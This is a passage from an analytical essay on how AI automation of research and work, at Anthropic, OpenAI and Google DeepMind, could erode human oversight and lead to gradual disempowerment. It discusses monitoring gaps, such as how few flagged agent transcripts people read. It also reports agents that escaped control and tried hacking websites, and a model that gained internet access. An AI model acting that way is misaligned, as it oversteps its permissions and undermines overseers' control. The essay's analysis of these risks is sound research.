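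These percentages do not show how much less code people write. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If people had written a fifth of it, each engineer would have written 1.6 times as much by hand as before. The true share was smaller than a fifth, and one employee had not written any code for about five months, but a high percentage for Claude mostly reflects how much code it has added. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

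In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely by itself. Pistillo and colleagues give definitions and figures that readers can use to work out roughly how the work was divided in August.

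| Level | Who does what | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy (AL5) | AI works without any human involvement | None |
| AI leads (AL4) | AI does most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result | 26% |
| AI collaborates (AL3) | AI does large parts under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the parts together | Over 64% |
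| Lower levels (AL0–AL2) | People do most of the work, with or without help from AI | Under 10% |

In February, Claude had led less than 1 percent of the work. That is a very fast change, but people can still be involved in work that Claude "leads." By this definition, the AI agent at the invoice company leads the work of paying suppliers even while the clerk approves every payment. The 26 percent is therefore evidence that people do less of the work, but it doesn't measure how much of it they check.

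The estimate also relies on Claude's own judgement. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the automation level. If Claude consistently overrates its own contribution, the 26 percent figure is too high, although the rise since February could still be real.

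Pistillo and colleagues worry that an average across a company's research can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task, if people remain closely involved in the rest. They would like companies to report such cases separately.

Whether Claude does the work as well as people depends on the task. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Like chess, this test has a fixed goal and a score that a computer can calculate immediately. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months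 earlier, but again a Claude model judged the results.

Engineers at Anthropic deleted or reversed Claude's code no more often than code written by people, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). As in He and colleagues' study of a software company, this measure includes only the problems that somebody noticed. Engineers also direct and review much of Claude's code, so the result shows that Claude and an engineer together produce code about as durable as an engineer's own, but it doesn't show what Claude would produce without the engineer.

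The results at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are more uneven. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). In November, it reported where its agents still fall short. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives some of the figures. Without human help, agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed at 75 percent of the complex programming tasks for running finished models.

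OpenAI also reports that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day a person worked in September, and 5.7 by November. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against reading the September figure as a threefold increase in research, because it measures running time, not discoveries. An experiment that runs overnight raises the figure by the same amount whether or not it finds anything useful.

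### Reviewing the work

As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, the company expected its engineers to move from writing code to reviewing it, and eventually to fall behind. The news site The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at the company.

Anthropic now has Claude review proposed code changes before they go into its software. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website claude.ai. People had missed those bugs, so Claude's review can add something to human review. But it would have missed the other two thirds, which is a reason to be careful about using it as a replacement.

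The bottleneck extends beyond code. By August 2026, interactive agents, which employees start and work with directly, were working six hours for every hour that Anthropic's employees worked, and 19 hours for every hour in the research organisation. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. One employee's description of the experience became the title of an article by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*.

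In interactive Claude sessions, the agent spends about 80 percent of the time waiting for a person. Its own work takes up the other fifth, so by Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast agent would make such a session only 1.25 times faster. Removing the waits would make it five times faster.

Some of these waits are unrelated to oversight, though. An agent also waits while its user is asleep, at lunch or busy with another agent, and it may be waiting only for its next instruction. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. The invoice company pays a clerk's salary even when the clerk is idle, but an idle agent may cost almost nothing. If one person can keep several agents going, that person can have a productive day despite long waits in each session.

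Employees have responded by building tools that show them what their agents are doing and by asking Claude to help manage other agents. Such work rose from 10 to 22 percent of interactive Claude sessions, though this doesn't measure its share of working time. Hochstein sees this as an example of an old finding in safety research, that automation changes people's work more than it reduces it. Overseers move from being "in the loop" to being "on" or "over" it, so someone who once read each result now reads a summary, perhaps one written by AI.

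People can also keep reviewing AI's work without understanding much of it. In a document released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". A company that counts approvals would still record those changes as checked by a human.

While engineers at Anthropic read code changes to check whether the code works and whether colleagues can maintain it, safety reviewers read transcripts, the records of what AI agents did, to find out whether an agent did something harmful or forbidden. Automated systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week at Anthropic, and people read about 50 of them.

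Only one or two transcripts in every thousand are flagged, from which Pistillo and colleagues calculate a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Safety reviewers therefore read about one in a million, or fewer. Pistillo and colleagues give a more cautious figure in their summary, less than 0.01 percent of agent activity. OpenAI's reports imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the records from its internal coding agents went on to further review. None of these figures count engineers' own reviews, so they don't show that engineers leave 99.99 percent of the code unread.

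People could never have done this job, so it would also be misleading to say that Anthropic took it away from them. If reading a transcript takes ten minutes, reading 50 million a week would keep more than 200,000 people busy full time, and the company has about 3,500 employees. The second premise describes firms that remove people from a check. Here there was too much work from the start for people to cover more than a tiny part of it, which can weaken oversight just as much even though nobody lost a job or decided to drop a check.

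People who hand a step to AI can stay at the company and do other work. An Anthropic team that wrote short texts for the website handed that work to Claude in the spring of 2026, then moved on to writing instructions and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50 percent more likely to change departments in a given month than they had been in 2025. But junior staff fell from 27 percent of technical hires in early 2025 to 9 percent by the time of the study. Unless the company finds another way to train people, it could eventually have fewer experienced staff who know the work well enough to review it.

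### Deciding

Pistillo and colleagues divide decisions in AI research into two kinds. Setting direction means choosing which questions to study and which experiments to run. Authorising means approving steps that could do serious or irreversible harm, such as releasing a model, starting an expensive training run or reducing the oversight of AI agents.

OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. At the leading companies, the most important approvals come from safety committees and from senior staff such as chief executives and chief scientists. Pistillo and colleagues therefore describe decision-making as the part of AI research that companies have handed over least.

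In their summary, they infer from the rise to 26 percent that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions such as safety assessments and releases. The number can't support that inference, because people approve the results even when Claude leads the work. A company could also let Claude lead hundreds of routine tasks without letting it decide on any releases.

There are better signs that AI is beginning to set the direction of research. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor did by itself and how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

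The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and had authority to choose which ones to run. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents had no authority to apply the findings to Anthropic's products. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Tests of research judgement suggest that models are getting better at choosing the next step.

It is unclear how firmly the companies intend to keep people involved in approvals. In a November 2026 filing, Anthropic wrote that it was considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as AI takes on more research, but it did not specify which ones. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of decisions they will not delegate to AI, and to report any case where an AI agent makes one anyway. A published list would make it harder for a company to quietly drop a human approval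 when it became inconvenient.

Pistillo and colleagues write that the companies expect to complete the handoff between 2027 and 2028. This claim is stronger than their two sources support. One is OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which gives March 2028 as the date for an automated AI researcher that works "under human supervision", so people would still be part of the process. The other is a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Anthropic's own essay gives no date for when AI will build its successors unaided. It labels that stage "20XX?" and says that it may never come, but could also come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

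### Where people are still needed

Google DeepMind gave a more modest account of automation in October 2026. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company had seen no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. One of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

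The 88 percent is compatible with Anthropic's 90 percent because Anthropic's figure measures how much code Claude wrote, while Google DeepMind's measures how many code changes needed a person to steer them. If an AI wrote every line of a change that an engineer steered from start to finish, the change would count towards the 90 percent at Anthropic and the 88 percent at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's figure implies that about 12 percent of code changes needed no human steering, while Anthropic found no measured area of research in which Claude worked with full autonomy. This doesn't show that Google DeepMind has automated more, because a single code change is much smaller than an area of research.

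The company's leadership has since sounded less cautious. In an interview published in late November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). An interview is weaker evidence than a report with measurements, but the October findings may already be out of date.

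METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times as fast or as high as 3.

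Much of the estimate depends on an index combining many test results. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would then be improving its models twice as fast as before, and 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. That speedup is small compared with the eightfold increase in code per engineer. Apparently, either code was not the main thing holding back progress, or much of the extra code was not very useful.

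The acceleration came mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia's summary, METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers at Anthropic saw early signs of such contributions. The first premise was therefore false for AI development as a whole, at least until October 2026. AI alone could do as well as AI with a person on some tasks, such as speeding up a given piece of code, but a company that removed all its researchers would have fallen behind.

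Outsiders can't fully check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, explaining that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Competition can therefore weaken outside oversight too, even when the company invites it.

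In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, the people who were supposed to notice that AI research was becoming dangerously automated may have noticed late.

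### Checks that companies add back

OpenAI has recently slowed its own work for safety. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It then introduced new requirements, which it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before the company releases it. OpenAI also now prepares safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

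OpenAI competes on having the best models, so going eleven days without training its best ones was a large sacrifice. The pause also shows that people at OpenAI could still stop the work when they wanted to, so they had not lost the kind of control the argument is about.

OpenAI added human checks in one of the most competitive industries in the world, apparently because something had gone wrong. This contradicts the simplest version of the second premise, that competition only ever removes such checks. Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits this better than Hendrycks's, since they expect organisations to learn from AI's failures and become more careful.

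Competition may even have helped. According to Pistillo and colleagues, agents at all the leading AI companies got out of control to a limited extent in 2026, and some tried to hack government websites and other companies. A company with a reputation for such incidents could lose customers or face stricter rules. There was also pressure from inside the industry, where 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a public statement in July about controlling the pace of AI development. The companies still need those employees, so their opinion carries some weight.

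A defender of the premise can answer that OpenAI added its reviews at a few major decisions, where a check takes relatively little time. Nobody has brought back human approval for each of an agent's actions, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because agents run for many more hours than people work. On this view, competition removes frequent checks and leaves the rare ones, at least for a while. This premise is narrower than the original but fits the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI better. If it is right, people also keep real power, as long as the reviewers understand what they are approving.

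As with the ten-hour job, even these rare checks would take up much of the total time if AI sped up the rest of the work enough. A two-week review adds 8 percent to a 26-week development process, but doubles the time if development takes two weeks. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration is far below the thirteenfold acceleration in this example, so companies have not yet faced the kind of pressure on the new reviews that the argument predicts.

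Adding checks after an incident also works only if someone notices the incident and the harm is limited. OpenAI noticed that a model had reached the internet, and it had time to stop and change its rules. A company that adds checks only after a failure has no protection against a first failure that is too serious to reverse.

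## Whether losing an economic role means losing control

People still run chess, although engines no longer play better with their help. According to the third premise of the argument, people would not keep control of a whole society in the same way, because their control over AI and institutions rests largely on the work they do. The fourth premise is that nothing replaces this control in time and that people find it hard to regain. Kulveit and colleagues defend both premises in detail.

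### Six claims about dependence

Their argument consists of six claims.

1. Economies, governments and other large systems mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep the systems that way by deliberate action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
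4. Where a system already rewards harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If many of them stop serving people at once, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually unable to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues call deliberate influence, such as a boycott, explicit. Implicit influence comes from being needed, and nobody has to exercise it on purpose. A ruler who despises farmers still has to keep them healthy enough to bring in the harvest. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* notes that besides striking, rebelling or voting, people can simply not be around to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence may matter more than votes, and that people underrate it because they have never seen a society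 without it.

Consumers can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and consumers have money because they do useful work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output. If AI does the work, the income behind that spending stops going mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what workers want.

Culture also depends on people. A belief that ruins its followers tends to die out, because their communities lose to others. But if AI systems can create and spread ideas by themselves, a destructive ideology can survive without healthy followers. Finally, states need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve as soldiers, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders.

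Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between companies, the state and public opinion can work against people as easily as it can protect them. The state can restrain companies, and public opinion can restrain the state, but the tobacco industry used its money for decades to sway both governments and public attitudes. Trying to fix the problem in one place can also move it elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, citizens can still buy things, but they now depend on the government for their money.

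Disempowerment might be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people remain comfortable or even grow richer, but their share of wealth and decision-making shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the Indigenous cultures of North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the countries around them. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be enough for a loss of control, since people whose material needs are met may still be unable to change or stop the institutions that govern them.

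### From taxes on AI to weaker representation

The easiest way to see the link between work and political power is to look at a government's budget. Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending, and $20 from taxes on company profits. AI then takes over most work. Wages shrink relative to profits, the government taxes AI companies more heavily, and eventually people supply $5 and companies $95.

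Once people no longer add value to production, schools and hospitals become almost purely an expense. Before, they partly paid for themselves, because educated, healthy workers paid more tax. A strike that halves what people pay in tax would now cost the government 2.5 percent of its revenue, down from 40 percent. A president who wants to postpone an election therefore has less to fear from angry citizens. Many citizens also live on government payments, which gives them more reason to fear the president, who may have an automated police force that never refuses an order.

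Each of these steps makes it easier for the government to ignore its citizens, but none gives it a new reason to do so. A government that has to win the next election still needs votes, wherever its money comes from. These steps therefore lead to a loss of control only if elections also stop working. Kulveit and colleagues suggest this could happen if politicians increasingly ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. People would still vote, but eventually neither they nor the politicians could follow what the state was doing. This is possible, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

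If the government in the example gets 95 percent of its revenue from a few companies, those companies gain much of the leverage that citizens have lost, because they can threaten to move abroad or stop investing.

### Oil states and Norway

Some governments, known as rentier states, live mainly on income from oil or another natural resource rather than from their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares these states with a future economy run on AI. Rentier states often suffer from a "resource curse", growing more slowly and having more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine argue that rulers who can sell oil have little reason to invest in their people, and that governments and companies living on income from AI would have even less. Oil fields run dry and still need some workers, while AI keeps improving and could also replace soldiers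 and officials.

Drago and Laine's evidence shows that oil states can turn out very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute Oman's welfare state to its rulers' fear of revolt. If Eibl and Hertog are right, the threat of revolt can give people leverage even when the state doesn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that this would last, because AI could help a government find rebels early and fight them with autonomous drones.

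Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil. It put the oil money into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per person, and it remains a wealthy democracy. Drago and Laine attribute this to Norway already having a stable democracy, working courts and a competent civil service with little corruption when it discovered oil. They also cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

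This finding weakens the comparison more than Drago and Laine acknowledge. Few countries are governed as well as Norway, as they stress, but many rich countries also had elections and independent courts long before they had capable AI, so Equatorial Guinea may be a poor guide to their future.

Norway still only partly tests whether people can lose their economic role and keep control. About 70 percent of its revenue comes from sources other than petroleum, and Norwegians staff its ministries, army and oil platforms. A state that needed its people for neither revenue nor staff would be new. Equatorial Guinea is also an imperfect example, because its president still needed human soldiers. Most of the population lived in misery anyway, so being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment.

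Economists also use the term "resource curse" for the claim that oil production crowds out manufacturing. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?*, finds that the experience of Norway, Australia and Chile does not support this claim. His finding about industry has little bearing on whether oil money makes governments ignore their citizens.

### Wages when AI can do all the work

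Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if AI could do every valuable kind of work and the supply of computing power kept growing. He divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while live entertainment may be supplementary. In his model, AI eventually takes on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it. Some supplementary work may be done only by people, because using computing power for it isn't worth the cost.

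In the simplest version, all work is a bottleneck and all workers have the same skill. Let *Q* be the economy's computing power, *L* the number of workers, *c* the computing power needed to replace one worker, and *A* the output from one unit of computing power. Total output is then

$$Y = A(Q + cL)$$

A worker who does a task frees *c* units of computing power for other uses, which is worth *Ac*. The wage settles at this amount, because an employer who had to pay more would use AI instead. Workers' share of all income is

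$$\frac{cL}{Q + cL}$$

Suppose 100 units of computing power could replace the whole workforce. If the economy has 100 units, workers receive half of all income. With 900 units they receive 10 percent, and with 9,900 units they receive 1 percent. Their wages are the same in all three cases, but the economy is 50 times larger with 9,900 units than with 100.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before it, they would produce output worth their old wages. If this were more than they earn in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible in a market that already uses everyone efficiently. So they must earn at least their old wages in the AI economy.

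The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is also scarce, the zone has to compete with AI for it, and wages may fall. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose access to necessities in the same way. Restrepo replies that total income from wages, land and similar resources would still rise. Landowners would benefit, but a tenant with a lower wage and a higher rent would be worse off.

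Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, call Restrepo's predictions striking. But they concern income, and his model contains no government that could take that income away. It describes an economy in which people are relatively disempowered but not poor. Restrepo writes, "In the AGI world, we would not be missed," using AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do all valuable work.

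### What the labour share measures

Workers' share of income in the United States is already unusually low. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the country is on track for its first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The share can fall even when pay rises, if profits grow faster.

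A separate official measure of the labor share, which covers nonfarm businesses, is also at a record low, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) shows. That measure stayed between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

Most of this decline came before today's AI. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that workers' share of national income had been mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Reuters reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in a November 2026 speech that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far. He also warned that AI could push labour's share down further.

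Workers can also have a low share of income without having low leverage, because leverage depends on how much output falls when they stop working. Suppose that output is √(*QL*), a standard textbook formula in which production requires both machines (*Q*) and workers (*L*). Workers receive half of all income, but if they all strike, output falls to zero. In Restrepo's AI economy, a strike by workers who receive half of all income only halves output, and a strike by workers who receive 1 percent reduces it by only 1 percent.

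The US economy is still much closer to the textbook case. Restrepo writes that it would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today. The 49.6 percent figure therefore shows how Americans divide their income, but hardly shows how much companies and the government need them. It would be a better measure of leverage if AI could do nearly everything without people. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, including the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

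### People who have rights without producing anything

A retired teacher, a six-year-old and an heir who lives on dividends produce nothing for the market. All of them have legal rights, and nobody expects the heir to lose the vote for not working. If these people can keep their rights without producing anything, perhaps everyone can.

Defenders of the third premise can answer that people who don't work, such as pensioners and heirs, live among people who do. Workers protect pensions partly because they expect to grow old, and many have children and elderly parents. An heir receives dividends because employees run the company, judges enforce its contracts and police officers deter thieves. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people use their own judgement when they apply laws. When AI has replaced these workers, the heir's rights will depend on whether AI systems still enforce those rights.

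This answer shows that pensioners don't prove a whole society could live that way, but it doesn't show that people's rights would disappear. People support pensions out of affection, habit and a sense of fairness as well as self-interest, and an automated court could enforce a pension as reliably as a human judge. The disagreement is about how far such motives would restrain a government that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Oman and Norway are somewhat hopeful examples, but the rulers of both countries still needed many people.

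### Owning the AI and keeping the vote

People might also replace their wages with income from AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that somebody will still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to human owners. If they do, competition between easily copied AI systems may push their wages down to what it costs to run them, and people could tax anything above that. Competition also gives owners no reason to give up their property, since they can let an AI system run a company unsupervised and still keep the profits.

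The critique is right that Kulveit and colleagues show why workers would lose income but say much less about how all human owners would lose theirs.

But most people own very little. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly three quarters of all wealth, and the poorer half hold 2 percent, according to figures reported by 方 (2026) in *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均*. If wages disappeared and households received income in proportion to their present wealth, the poorer half would get 2 percent of all income. The critique accepts that economic power would become highly concentrated.

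Voters could prevent this, because half of the population, nearly a majority, would have an obvious interest in sharing the income more equally. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing what it earns, much as Norway does with oil. Barr thinks the gains might also spread through the market, if competition makes AI cheap and widely available.

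A universal income would again make citizens dependent on the state. Personally owned shares would give them somewhat more independence, because a government would have to confiscate property from millions of voters to take the shares away. But both arrangements rely on working courts and elections, so neither explains by itself why courts and elections would keep working.

Even owners whose property is secure may lose power if they don't understand what they own. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats kept their land, but it was no longer the source of power. In an economy that AI changes every few months, most shareholders would have to let AI choose their investments and then trust its account of how those investments were doing.

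### AI that does what its owners want

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that truthful, aligned AI could advise owners, who would not need to understand the economy themselves. With an honest and brilliant adviser, a landowner in 1800 might have sold some fields and bought shares in canals and factories. Handing decisions to AI might even give people more effective control, because AI would be better at getting them what they want. This fits Chin and colleagues' definition of control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them.

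It is also hard to see, according to the critique, how the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies could lose control if their AI told them the truth. They would learn in advance that competition was about to disempower them, and they would be few enough to negotiate a way out. The critique includes an estimate, presented as rough and personal, that everyone losing control despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

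Kulveit and colleagues can reply that each AI system may follow its instructions while society as a whole moves away from what people want. For example, a company's AI might lobby against a safety law because its managers asked it to. Every manager in the industry might prefer the law, but none wants to be the only one who stops lobbying. A truthful AI would explain the problem to all of them, but they would still have the same reason to keep lobbying.

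How serious this is depends on how many people have to agree. A dozen leaders who deal with each other for years can punish anyone who breaks an agreement, and governments can regulate companies. The critique also develops a harder case, with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and customers who prefer AI that flatters them. In that case, people gradually adopt beliefs that justify giving AI more freedom, and those who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority. The critique calls this version more convincing than expected, but the AI in it is no longer fully aligned.

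Even if the critique is right, most people could still lose control. According to the critique, Kulveit and colleagues' account is much more plausible if a small elite keeps power while everyone else loses it. An ordinary citizen who can't vote out the government, go on strike or understand the law has lost control whether or not someone else can still switch off the AI. The objection from aligned AI is therefore strong against the claim that all of humanity will lose control, but weak against the claim that most people will.

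### Whether people could respond in time

A slow loss of control should be easier to stop than a sudden one. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand the problem better once it begins and will be able to use AI to help solve it, which means much of the work can wait. If literally everyone were about to lose power, they would also have a strong reason to prevent it.

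Kulveit and colleagues are less confident because the remedies they consider, such as requiring human oversight or limiting what AI may own, make an economy less productive. That gives companies a reason to evade the rules and countries a reason not to adopt them. People's ability to respond can also weaken while they wait. For example, workers who strike for a share in AI companies can succeed only as long as the strike hurts someone.

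Wages may give little warning before people lose their economic role. In a simplified scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Restrepo finds a similar pattern for particular skills when progress in software, rather than a shortage of computing power, limits the pace of automation. Workers who do the last tasks AI can't do are scarce and can earn a large premium, but they lose it as soon as AI can do those tasks too. Total wages in his model still end up higher than before AI, but workers could be earning the most just before they lose their bargaining power.

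Norway had its institutions in place before the oil money arrived. By the same logic, people are in the best position to secure ownership, voting rights and independent courts now, while employers and governments still need them. This is a reason to doubt that securing these protections can wait. It also counts against the fourth premise, because people can use their leverage now to build protections that don't depend on their jobs.

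Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, but write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest, among other things, giving people AI delegates to represent their interests in negotiations and politics too fast or complex for them to follow. A delegate would help a citizen who had lost all economic leverage, provided the citizen could tell whether it was representing them faithfully.

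## The objection that people must set the goals

Critics of the first premise, that AI alone does at least as well as AI with a person, can argue that people must set the goals. An AI delegate, for example, needs a citizen to represent. Work is good or bad only relative to what somebody wants, and a system can get better at reaching a goal without learning which goal to reach. An AI system could run the invoice company without error and still need the owners to say whether they prefer higher profits or happier suppliers. On this view, every production process will always need people to say what it is for, however much AI improves.

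Schneier distinguishes questions of fact from questions of judgement, which have no correct answer. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, so a patient should want the most accurate tool. Immigration policy is a question of judgement, as is a quarrel between someone who wants to play music and a neighbour who wants quiet. Schneier imagines that people might work out the rules, while machines apply them and refer the hard cases back to people.

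People's wishes also change. Michael Schrage argues that alignment is the wrong aim for AI agents, according to MIT IDE, a research group that studies the digital economy. He says an agent that perfectly fits what someone wanted in the past may keep them from becoming who they now want to be. If Schrage is right, people can't set their goals just once and would have to stay involved in updating them.

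Programmers already divide the work roughly this way. Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code and found that they decide what to build, while the agent decides how to build it.

### Interests, problems and specifications

"Setting goals" can mean having an interest, choosing a problem, or specifying what counts as success. Suppose the residents of a town have an interest in their children getting to school safely. An official chooses a problem by deciding to work on speeding rather than street lighting. A colleague then turns the residents' vague wish into a specification, such as an average speed below 30 km/h on six named roads between eight and nine in the morning.

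Only the residents can have the residents' interests, and having them takes no skill. Choosing a problem and writing a specification are jobs that some people do better than others, and AI may learn to do them better than anyone. The objection is certain to hold only for interests, and having an interest in an outcome doesn't give anyone a role in producing it. A patient under anaesthetic has a strong interest in the operation but no control over it, even if the surgeons work entirely for the patient's benefit.

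A process can also continue after it has stopped serving anybody. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory keeps making bottles for six months after its owner should have stopped it.

Questions of judgement can also contain questions of fact. A reader of Schneier's blog replied that once a society has decided how to combine its members' values, there is probably a best policy, and AI might find it more easily than people. Deciding how to combine the values is still a judgement, so the reply narrows Schneier's claim without refuting it. Another reader noted that people once thought only humans could play chess at grandmaster level, and asked what people will do when someone claims that a system is better than they are at ethics or politics.

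### Choosing what to work on

AI research is a good place to test whether AI can choose problems, because AI companies are trying to automate the field. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic raises the objection against its own forecast. It says that people still choose the problems, and that this may be the work that matters most. The company has tested a small part of that skill, choosing the next step in an investigation.

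Anthropic studied real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

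Since Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. To check whether the judge was biased towards AI, the company also tested 127 moments when the researcher's step was already strong. In those cases, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

If that 20 percent also holds for Mythos Preview, and *w* is the share of moments when the researcher is going wrong, the model would win half of all comparisons when

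$$0.64w + 0.20(1-w) = 0.5$$

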